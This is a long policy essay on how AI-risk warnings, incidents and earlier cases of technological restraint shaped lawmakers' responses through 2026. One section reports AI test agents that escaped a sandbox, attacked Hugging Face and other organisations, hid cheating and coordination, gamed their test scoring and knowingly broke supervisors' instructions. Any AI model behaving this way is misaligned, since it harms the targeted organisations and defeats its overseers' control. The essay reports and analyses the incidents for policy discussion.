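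The letter described a danger that had not yet happened, and the experts who wrote it admitted how uncertain it was. But they were the government's own experts, and Churchill had likewise received the calculations on the atomic bomb through his scientific adviser. Burnham also had a recent example, a cyberattack the week before that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline. He said the attackers had used AI. He told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become an important issue since he took office in July. The letter and the attack came so close together that nobody can tell which mattered more.

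Burnham then set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. These steps don't yet limit what any company may build. Few governments have access to similar advice. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's.

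### AI 2027

A story can also reach people who would never ask for a briefing. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a largely month-by-month account of the next few years. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models, and the two countries race. By late 2027 the company has evidence that its newest system is working against it. In one ending, the company carries on and AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the company slows down and regains control.

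The scenario reached the White House within weeks. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if things seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He took the subject seriously, but the scenario had also given him a vivid picture of a rival who might win. He was blunter in 2026, after the hacking incidents. Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* quotes him as telling AI companies, "if you’re building Frankenstein, stop".

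One objection to *AI 2027* is that its details make it more persuasive without making it more likely, as in the conjunction fallacy. If the story depends on ten developments, each with a probability of 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. A reader who does not believe the model would be stolen may still accept the general danger, and *AI 2027* never claimed that events would follow its scenario. But people who remember the story may forget that it came with this qualification.

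The date in the title caused a related problem. The authors chose 2027 because, when they began writing, it seemed the most likely single year, although some of them thought a later date was more likely than not. By November 2025, Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030". Anyone who had taken the title as a prediction could then say the forecasters had been wrong.

The authors also published the models behind their dates, which allowed other people to find weaknesses. In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal criticised a version in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles faster and faster. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each one after that takes 10 per cent less time, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

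4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On that assumption, AI can complete tasks of any length within four years, whether it starts with one-minute or one-hour tasks. The early date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and little on measurements of current AI. The authors also gave weight to other curves and later revised their model. Few officials would have found this assumption by reading the story, but specialists could find and debate it, as physicists had with the first estimate of the critical mass.

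### Forecasters who stayed apart

Even people with plenty of time to consider the arguments may not agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, describes a project involving 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group were all specialists in AI or related risks, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They spent about two months in 2023 reading and discussing each other's arguments and looking for the causes of their disagreement.

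| Median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The two groups were still very far apart. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12 per cent is odds of about 1 to 830. To move from 0.12 to 20 per cent under Bayes' rule, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

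The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-percentage-point gap between the groups by only about one point. The groups agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Severe harm included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. Much of their disagreement was about how soon AI would become powerful enough to do such harm, and how well societies would respond before then.

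The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the result doesn't show how far apart experts are in general. AI has also improved a great deal since 2023, and some participants may have changed their minds. But the sceptics had heard the case in detail and had time to question it, so they didn't disagree out of ignorance. An official who first hears the argument in a briefing may also remain unconvinced.

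Even the sceptics' estimate is a reason to act. If the catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive today, a 0.12 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about ten million lives. That would justify paying for safety tests and perhaps much more. Halting AI development is harder to justify on the same figure, since AI might also save many lives, for example by speeding up medical research.

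### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Officials also have to judge warnings from people who sell AI. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies talk about future catastrophes to draw attention away from the harm they already do. Tobacco companies used to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He says AI executives found that it works better to offer politicians a more exciting danger.

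Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which dealt with problems such as discrimination. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed. In the same speech, she praised the American companies' voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months later she pushed to weaken the Act.

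Companies were also lobbying against the Act in other ways, so this sequence doesn't show that the warning weakened it. The law the EU adopted in 2024 still covered discrimination and added duties for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models. If the executives talked about extinction to escape regulation, they only partly succeeded. Hoes and Gilardi also found in their experiments that headlines about catastrophe did not reliably reduce people's concern about present harms, although they tested the public, not officials.

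Other critics suspect that the companies want strict licensing rules because large firms can afford to comply and small rivals can't. Companies with that motive should welcome binding rules for powerful models, while companies that only want to distract politicians should resist them. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill aimed at catastrophic harm from AI. Their opposition fits the distraction theory better than the licensing theory, but it also fits a company that believes in the danger and doesn't want to slow down while its competitors carry on.

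The suspicion applies least to people who ask for things the companies don't want. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. When several company heads called for slower development in September 2026, ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, called this inadequate and asked governments to prohibit superintelligence. Campaigners have interests too, since they need donations and attention, but a ban would stop the companies from finishing the product they are trying to build.

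If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning isn't evidence either way. An official should then judge the danger on other evidence, not conclude that it is invented. DuPont stood to profit from replacing CFCs when it supported limits on them, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer. The Labour MP Darren Jones argues that governments must step in whether or not the AI warnings are genuine, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

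Officials are harder to persuade when they distrust the source of a warning. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, said after an AI summit in Delhi that people in global policy circles often see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea and think it slightly disreputable to discuss powerful AI. The head of CeSIA says that in every meeting since Mythos, before he can tell officials that AI really is becoming more capable, he has had to concede that Anthropic is good at marketing and that its claims are somewhat inflated.

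## AI harms and incidents, and what lawmakers did after them

An official who distrusts AI companies' warnings can still see that a teenager has died or that somebody has broken into a firm's servers. If concrete warnings spread more easily than abstract ones, we would expect lawmakers to have acted sooner on harms like these than on the risk of catastrophe. They mostly did, but how long they took depends a great deal on which event you count from.

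### Deepfakes, chatbot deaths and catastrophic risk

Since late 2017, people have used AI to make sexual deepfakes, which are fake pornographic images and videos of real people. Congress passed no law against them for more than seven years. In October 2023, a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make nude pictures of her and her friends and shared them. Berry campaigned with Senator Ted Cruz for the Take It Down Act, which the House passed 409 to 2 and President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to publish real or fake intimate images of someone without their consent, and required websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request.

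Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to produce huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real women, and some of children. The European Union then amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate such images, with effect from 2 December 2026. The same amendments postponed most of the act's duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until at least December 2027.

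California's chatbot law, SB 243, followed the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine. Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI in October 2024. A state senator introduced the bill three months later, and Garcia testified for it. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill seven weeks after that. Companies that offer companion chatbots must now have a procedure for users who mention suicide and must remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. The Raine case can't have inspired the bill, which was introduced seven months before the lawsuit, but it may have helped in the final weeks.

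Two weeks before signing SB 243, Newsom signed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, although no AI catastrophe had happened. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The definition includes a model evading its developer's control. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois later added its own law on catastrophic risk, SB 315.

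| Subject | Event | Law | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes, US | Berry's case, October 2023 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 |
| Sexual deepfakes, EU | Grok images, January 2026 | Ban applies from December 2026 | 11 |
| Chatbot deaths, California | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | SB 243, October 2025 | 12 |
| Catastrophic risk, California | Company heads' and scientists' extinction statement, May 2023 | SB 53, September 2025 | 28 |
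| Catastrophic risk, New York | The same statement | RAISE Act, December 2025 | 31 |

By these dates, lawmakers took about twice as long to act on the abstract danger. But if we count from the first sexual deepfakes instead of Berry's case, the American deepfake law was the slowest of the five. In the six years before Berry's case, deepfakes had already harmed many people, most of them adult women whom legislators did not know by name.

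The laws differ more in content than in speed. The deepfake laws forbid specific conduct, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to write down their plans and report serious incidents. They can still build any model they like. Legislators could ban deepfake pornography easily because they knew exactly what to forbid and hardly anyone would defend it. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether. He was unwilling to restrict a popular product that far, even though teenagers' deaths and their parents' grief were in the news.

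The table also leaves out visible harms that produced no law. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in 2020 had a named victim, an obvious cause and extensive press coverage, yet in the following five years Congress passed no law on police use of facial recognition.

### Data centres on the ballot

Voters moved faster than legislators against data centres. In early April 2026, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed only five local votes on data centres for the whole year. On 3 November there were 41, in ten states. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that voters favoured limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under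 1,000 people, which rejected a new review requirement. The side that wanted limits had also won all six earlier votes that year.

Other trackers give slightly different totals because they include different measures. For example, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counts 45, but it also finds that data center opponents lost only once.

The voters mainly objected to having a data centre nearby. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, heavy water use and secretive deals between officials and developers. Many of the Midwestern measures set a limit of 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. That is roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes, and far below what a large AI data centre uses.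 Someone who voted for such a limit may have no opinion about losing control of AI.

The margins also exaggerate how strongly the public opposes data centres. The Ohio city of Sunbury passed its ban with 79 per cent of the vote, and Perry approved its restrictions with 87 per cent. A statewide poll in October found that only 55 per cent of Ohio adults opposed data centres in their own communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Most of the votes took place where opponents had organised, often because a company wanted to build there, so they aren't a fair sample of the country.

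The votes will not slow AI much by themselves, either. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits to go ahead. National Law Review says data centres already in operation may become more valuable because they will face fewer new competitors. State governments have been more reluctant than towns to restrict data centres. MultiState reports that Maine's legislature voted to pause construction until November 2027, but the governor vetoed the bill. Campaigners in Ohio needed 413,487 signatures to put a statewide ban on the 2026 ballot. They failed to get it on the ballot and are collecting signatures again.

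Senator Bernie Sanders has tried to use this anger to address the abstract danger. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. Its opening findings cite experts' warnings of catastrophic consequences. A homeowner worried about her electricity bill and a researcher worried about extinction could both support the moratorium. Their coalition might not last, though, because a company could satisfy the homeowner by paying for its own power station.

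### AI agents that broke into real organisations

In July 2026, AI systems did several things that researchers had warned about. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment it believed was isolated. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand agents escaped, tried to hide their cheating and coordination, and told one another they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

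METR, a research group that investigated the attack, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Axios reported that the agents were looking for answers to their assignment, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI took another four days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible.

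Other companies had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and Meta has acknowledged an escape too, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. AI agents also entered the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Almost every Australian relies on Medicare, so it was more familiar to them than Hugging Face, which few people outside the industry had heard of.

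According to the abstract argument for loss of control, an AI system with a goal will look for ways to reach it that its developers did not intend, which could include gaining access to more computers and deceiving anyone who might interfere. The July agents did both, so the argument no longer rests only on theory. But the argument also includes a prediction that people will eventually be unable to stop such a system, and OpenAI did stop its agents once it knew about them. The agents had no detectable goal beyond a good test result, and nobody was hurt.

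An official could therefore treat the attack as an ordinary security failure and ask OpenAI to build a better enclosure. This would help, but it has a weakness that simple arithmetic shows. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of finding a way out, and a company runs 1,000 agents for ten days. The chance that at least one finds a way out is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

An enclosure ten times as secure cuts this chance to about 10 per cent, but it returns to 63 per cent if the company then runs ten times as many agents. These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats the agents' attempts as independent. It also understates the problem in one respect, because if the agents can exchange messages, only one of them needs to succeed.

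On the loss-of-control reading, it is more worrying that the agents tried to get out at all, even though their own messages showed that they were breaking the rules. A company that accepts this reading has to change what its systems try to do, and no one yet knows how to do that reliably. California's SB 53 already required developers to report some incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. It did not require any particular enclosure or training method, so it could help the state learn about an escape but not prevent one.

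### What officials did in the following months

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, and New York's city council questioned AI companies and former employees in October. By then the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating the leading AI companies. That investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so it doesn't count as a response.

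Governments as a whole responded less. On 1 and 2 September, the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against creating new AI regulators. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem", according to Forkast. Diplomats had probably settled much of the text before July, but no member refused to endorse it after the attack.

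Trump dismissed the warnings. In mid-September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and later that month he accepted the companies' promise to police themselves. According to The Standard, an executive order from his administration rules out compulsory licensing of new models before release but includes measures against national security risks. AI developers can let American intelligence agencies examine their models before release, according to TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. Trump has also signed orders to limit regulation by the states, which have passed the only American laws on catastrophic AI risk.

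The White House has thus accepted that powerful models can be dangerous in the wrong hands, and wants to know what they can do. Intelligence agencies and companies' security teams can investigate this without believing that humans could lose control of AI. In Britain, Burnham went further by repeating his experts' warning about loss of control.

The two American politicians who most clearly took up the loss-of-control model already held it before the attack. Hawley's bill, which LegisLetter lists as *S. 2938*, went to a Senate committee in September 2025, ten months earlier. According to CongressDocket, it would make the government test advanced AI systems, and its list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control and scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers. Sanders had cited experts' warnings of catastrophe in his data centre bill in March. The attack gave both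 men a strong example, but there is little sign that it persuaded senators who were not already worried.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September, about six weeks after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents. They relied heavily on the incident in their announcement, quoting some of the agents' messages, including "We should obey collective", and added that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar followed in the House a day later.

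The bill's two main parts would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its staff and safety rules in place. According to The Standard, the pause would cover systems whose training takes at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The head of the department would adjust the threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already public.

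To see how much computing that is, suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. One chip would need

10²⁵ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds,

or nearly 800 years. A data centre with 10,000 such chips would need about 29 days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice the threshold, so the pause would stop work on much more than the most advanced models. Hawley's bill and SB 53 both start at 10²⁶, ten times higher.

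Superintelligence is harder to define than computing power. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Companies could reasonably ask whether some models already on sale meet that description. The Standard describes the House bill's test as surpassing people in most fields, which fewer systems would meet. Both accounts also include systems able to disempower humanity, which puts the loss-of-control model into the bill. Nobody could safely test for that ability by letting a system try.

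People who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose their authorisation to operate, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could also order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled. The United States would seek agreements to stop other countries building superintelligence, but the domestic pause wouldn't depend on reaching one, so critics argue that the pause could help China catch up.

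The bill was still in committee in November, when Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the midterm elections. The day after the elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. She represents one wing of the party. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. If both chambers passed a new version, Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted.

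It is also unclear how much AI helped the Democrats. In an NBC exit poll that Engadget cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Pollsters asked about the two together, so the figure doesn't show how many voters had superintelligence in mind. Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but his complaint was about buildings and bills. Landes argues in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the data centre votes give lawmakers leverage over where companies build and what they pay, but do not show that the country agrees on banning advanced models.

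### Elmore's conditions for a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI hope for a warning shot, a limited incident that alerts people to a larger danger of the same kind. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, calls this hope a fantasy. She thinks an event changes people's minds only if it meets three conditions. People must already know that the information it provides would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action. They must be able to recognise it quickly, and it must point to something they should do next.

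She imagines an AI that runs machines in intensive care and kills several thousand patients because it has decided this would reduce suffering and costs. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty update, while some relatives suspect murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have lost interest, and some of those who believe the findings start a debate about end-of-life care instead.

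The attack on Hugging Face was much easier to recognise than that, and it largely met Elmore's second condition. OpenAI identified its agents within days, and the agents had left a written record in plain English. Investigators published their reports by the end of August, while the story was still in the news.

The first condition depended on the audience. Hawley and Sanders already thought of AI in a way that made escaping agents a sign of worse to come. An official who thought of AI as ordinary software would be more likely to see a flaw in the sandbox. Even specialists may disagree about what an incident means. Elmore recalls that AI safety researchers used to agree that they would want to stop if they ever caught a model pretending to share its developers' aims. When Anthropic reported something close to this in an experiment, the researchers argued about whether it counted.

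The third condition, a clear next action, was the weakest. After the attack, different people asked for better enclosures, independent inspectors, a licensing system, a pause or a ban, and a person could reasonably have chosen any of these. In the data centre votes, by contrast, residents already knew what a higher electricity bill would mean for them, could see the building site, and had the next action printed on the ballot paper.

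Elmore's conditions fit these events well, but they would fit almost any outcome, because she can judge whether people were ready for an incident by whether it changed their opinions. Her main positive example is her own reaction to ChatGPT, which led her to leave her job and, months later, to found PauseAI US. That is one person's experience, and it isn't obvious that a talking computer pointed her to any particular action. A stronger test would be to survey people before an incident, group them by what they believe, and compare how much each group changes afterwards. No one appears to have done this for the July attack.

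Some commenters on her post would rather prepare for such moments than argue about whether they will come. One suggests keeping finished policy proposals ready for when officials are unusually attentive. This is similar to Kingdon's view that a crisis helps only when a workable policy is ready. Sanders could announce a bill within weeks partly because he had already been working on AI legislation before the attack.

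Other writers doubt that even a large shock would help. *Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies the book Soares presented at Harvard, calls it a fantasy that a big enough shock would make the world behave sensibly, and points to the muddled response to COVID-19. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* mentions a study in which even incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage would have had only a limited effect on sceptics' estimates. By that standard, a break-in at a technology company that hurt nobody should hardly have affected those estimates.

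The sceptics can defend this, because a limited incident shows both that something went wrong and that people contained it before it did serious damage. TVW reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers the risk of a takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling what people read. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes somebody who would accept much stronger measures given evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" and enough detail to write rules that work. The July attack provided some of that detail about enclosures and about agents that communicate with each other, but less about how capable a system must be before nobody can stop it.

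A warning shot can also speed up a technology. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Americans feared that a rocket able to carry a satellite could also carry a nuclear warhead. Congress responded within a year by voting large sums for education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled, according to *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*. The July attack could similarly lead officials to speed up AI if they learn from it only that AI is now very good at hacking.

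### Stronger models and insiders' warnings

It is hard to tell how much effect the incidents themselves had, because AI companies also released much stronger models in 2026, and some of their own staff and leaders warned about them in public. Common Dreams reported in November that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, had written that people could lose control of self-improving systems. It also quoted Geoffrey Hinton's warning that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Wang was apparently reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who said he had used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Other mathematicians had not verified the proof, but the claim still set off another round of demands for regulation.

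The heads of the AI companies began calling for slower development on 12 September, so their appeal can't have prompted the bill that Sanders and Casar announced on 3 September. The attack is a more plausible cause, although the two men also cited the companies' earlier promises to stop if their models became unsafe. By the time of the midterms, officials had heard about the attack, the company heads' appeal, a researcher's resignation and months of arguments over data centres, and nobody can use the public record to separate the effects of each.

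The insiders' warnings were also not independent of the incidents. If the attack made some executives and researchers speak out, and their words then persuaded a member of Congress, the attack caused part of that persuasion even if she never mentions it. Subtracting the effect of the warnings would then understate the effect of the attack. It is just as easy to overstate the attack's effect by crediting it with all the warnings, since many insiders had been warning about loss of control for years and would have become more worried as their models improved, whether or not any agents escaped.

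Politicians' own arguments give a few clues. In September, Sanders and Casar mentioned the agents' behaviour near the top of their announcement. In November, Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn about catastrophe before Congress regulated the industry, and Sanders cited the concerns of leading scientists. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang's warning included no promise that Meta would slow down and no request that a government make it do so.

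## What earlier restraint implies for slowing AI

People can fear losing control of AI and still see no point in asking anyone to slow down. They may think that AI is too profitable to stop, that if one company holds back, another will go ahead, and that if the United States regulates, China will take the lead. This belief can keep a warning from leading to action, the last stage, even when the listener accepts the whole argument about the danger.

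*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022) quotes a typical argument against trying to slow AI. The researcher Steven Byrnes predicted that attempts to slow AGI research through regulation would fail, because politicians, voters and businesses all like science for the jobs it creates and the diseases it cures. He also thought such attempts would make AI researchers see people who worry about safety as enemies.

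### Grace's reply and Maas's list

Grace answers that people pursue very few of the technologies they could. She lists valuable technologies that she thinks would have advanced or spread much faster without concern about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, genetically modified (GM) food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. American regulators, for instance, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

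She also argues that money drives technology less strongly than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930.

The penicillin story is weak evidence about AI, because investors overlooked penicillin but have not overlooked AI. The vaccine ban is a closer comparison, since regulators held back something they knew might be valuable. It also illustrates how restraint can do harm. If one of those vaccines would have worked, the ban may have led to many deaths.

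Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, wrote online that he had collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, though many needed much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them. States began or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radioactive dust as a weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it.

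Maas thinks people underestimate how often this kind of restraint happens. People remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed better than the weapons nobody built. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, which looks at protests against technology, similarly argues that people who consider AI unstoppable tend to focus on the economic and geopolitical pressures behind it and neglect the historical record.

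### Which cases count

People drop technologies for many reasons, so a long list of dropped technologies can mislead. A case is good evidence that AI could be slowed only if it passes three tests: people could have built the technology, it would have been profitable, and concern about harm was the main thing that held it back. The table applies these tests to five well-known cases.

| Technology | Feasible? | Would it have paid? | Did concern about harm hold it back? | Length of restraint | Reversal by 2026 |
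|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Probably, since scientists have cloned monkeys | Doubtful, with few likely customers | Yes | 29 years | None known |
| Germline editing (changing genes that children inherit) | Yes | Possibly | Yes | 11 years | Start-ups have raised money for research |
| Solar geoengineering | Probably | For a hot country, perhaps | Largely | 16 years | Small private releases |
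| GM crops in Europe | Yes | Yes | Largely | 28 years | Partial, for gene-edited crops |
| Supersonic flight over American land | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, because of noise | 52 years | Trump ordered repeal in 2025 |

How long a restraint has lasted depends on when one starts counting. For cloning, the count starts in 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. They had needed 277 attempts to produce her, so cloning people the same way would have meant many failed pregnancies and probably some badly damaged children. Many countries banned human cloning, but hardly anyone wanted to buy a cloned child, so companies gave up little.

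Germline editing comes closer to passing all three tests. In 2015 an international meeting of scientists said it would be irresponsible to go ahead before they had settled questions of safety and public consent. Three years later, He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls in China, and a court there sent him to prison. Grace finds it striking that countries with very different cultures have held back without an explicit agreement, although she thinks editing could make them more competitive. The benefit is less certain than she suggests, because parents can already avoid most serious inherited diseases by having embryos screened.

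Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, much as a volcanic eruption did in 1991. In 2010 the countries in the UN's biodiversity convention asked governments to delay using it, and Harvard researchers later cancelled a small outdoor experiment after years of opposition. A company can't easily charge people for a cooler planet, though a country suffering from extreme heat might gain from it.

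Europe's restraint on GM crops passes the tests most clearly. Farmers in the Americas were already growing these crops profitably when European governments stopped approving new ones in 1998. Approvals resumed in 2004, but mostly for imports, and European farmers still grow very little GM maize and almost no other GM crops. Europe therefore accepted a commercial disadvantage for decades while its competitors kept growing them, though it still got some of the benefits by feeding its livestock imported GM soya. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to free many gene-edited crops from the GM rules.

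The American ban on supersonic flight over land, from 1973, followed a harm that people could hear. In 1964 the government had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could not live with the booms. By the time Trump ordered the ban's repeal in June 2025, engineers were working on aircraft that, if successful, would remove the reason for the ban by making the booms much quieter on the ground.

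CFCs and Germany's nuclear reactors also pass the tests, though CFC makers had substitutes to sell and Germany had coal. People have therefore sometimes held back a profitable technology, but there are few recorded cases where the technology was as profitable as AI.

### Cases that failed for other reasons

Sceptics reply that many of the technologies on these lists failed because they cost too much or didn't work. Several of Maas's examples support them. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years, until 1733, because nobody had thought of it. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the short range of the batteries is a likelier reason.

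Maas accepts that the reasons for restraint are hard to separate, and says only that "in a few cases" it seems to have come from genuine concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. The research group AI Impacts keeps a similar list that includes CFCs, airships and GM crops, and describes them as plausible cases it has not investigated.

Even a verified list wouldn't show how common restraint is, because nobody has counted the dangerous technologies that people went ahead with. Suppose 16 of the 160 cases passed all three tests. If 50 profitable technologies had ever seemed dangerous enough to stop, people would have stopped about a third of them, but if there had been 1,000, they would have stopped fewer than 2 per cent.

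But concern about harm can be part of why a technology is unprofitable. Safety rules made reactors more expensive, and the ban on supersonic flight over land closed many routes where Concorde might have made money. Maas also warns that when a government drops a project because of its risks, people later assume it would never have worked anyway.

### How AI differs

Maas names some features that helped governments and companies hold back from technologies in the past. The technology took a long time to develop, the reward was uncertain, and there was nothing to sell along the way. One institution controlled it, so one decision could end it. The public also disliked it. In 2022, he thought these features were weak or missing in AI.

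Cloning researchers had nothing to sell until they succeeded, but AI companies sell each model while they work on the next, so a pause would cost them income almost at once. Investors also expect them to keep growing. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News (2026). AI has no single owner either, since several companies in at least two countries can train advanced models. Public opinion has changed the most. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and voters in many towns had rejected data centres.

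Rivalry between states is a larger difference. An American farmer with better maize could undersell a European one, but he could not threaten Europe's security. A government may fear that a rival with better AI could break into its military networks or design superior weapons. Vance gave this sort of reason for doubting that the United States could pause. The nuclear programmes on Maas's list also had military value, and most of the governments involved still gave them up. But many had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and no ally could reassure both the United States and China in that way.

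AI also improves quickly, which leaves little time to negotiate. The ozone treaty came 13 years after the first warning, and governments then tightened it over several more years. An agreement on AI that took as long would cover systems very different from the ones that prompted it.

### Whether AI is an arms race

In an arms race, each side does better by building weapons whatever the other does. Grace argues that AI may be different, because a disaster could destroy the winner too. She illustrates this with a simple game in which two sides each have 10 units of wealth and building costs 1. If only one side builds, it takes the other's 10. But if either side builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything. The table shows the average result for one side.

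| | The other side builds | The other side holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds | −6 | −1 |
| This side holds back | −10 | 0 |

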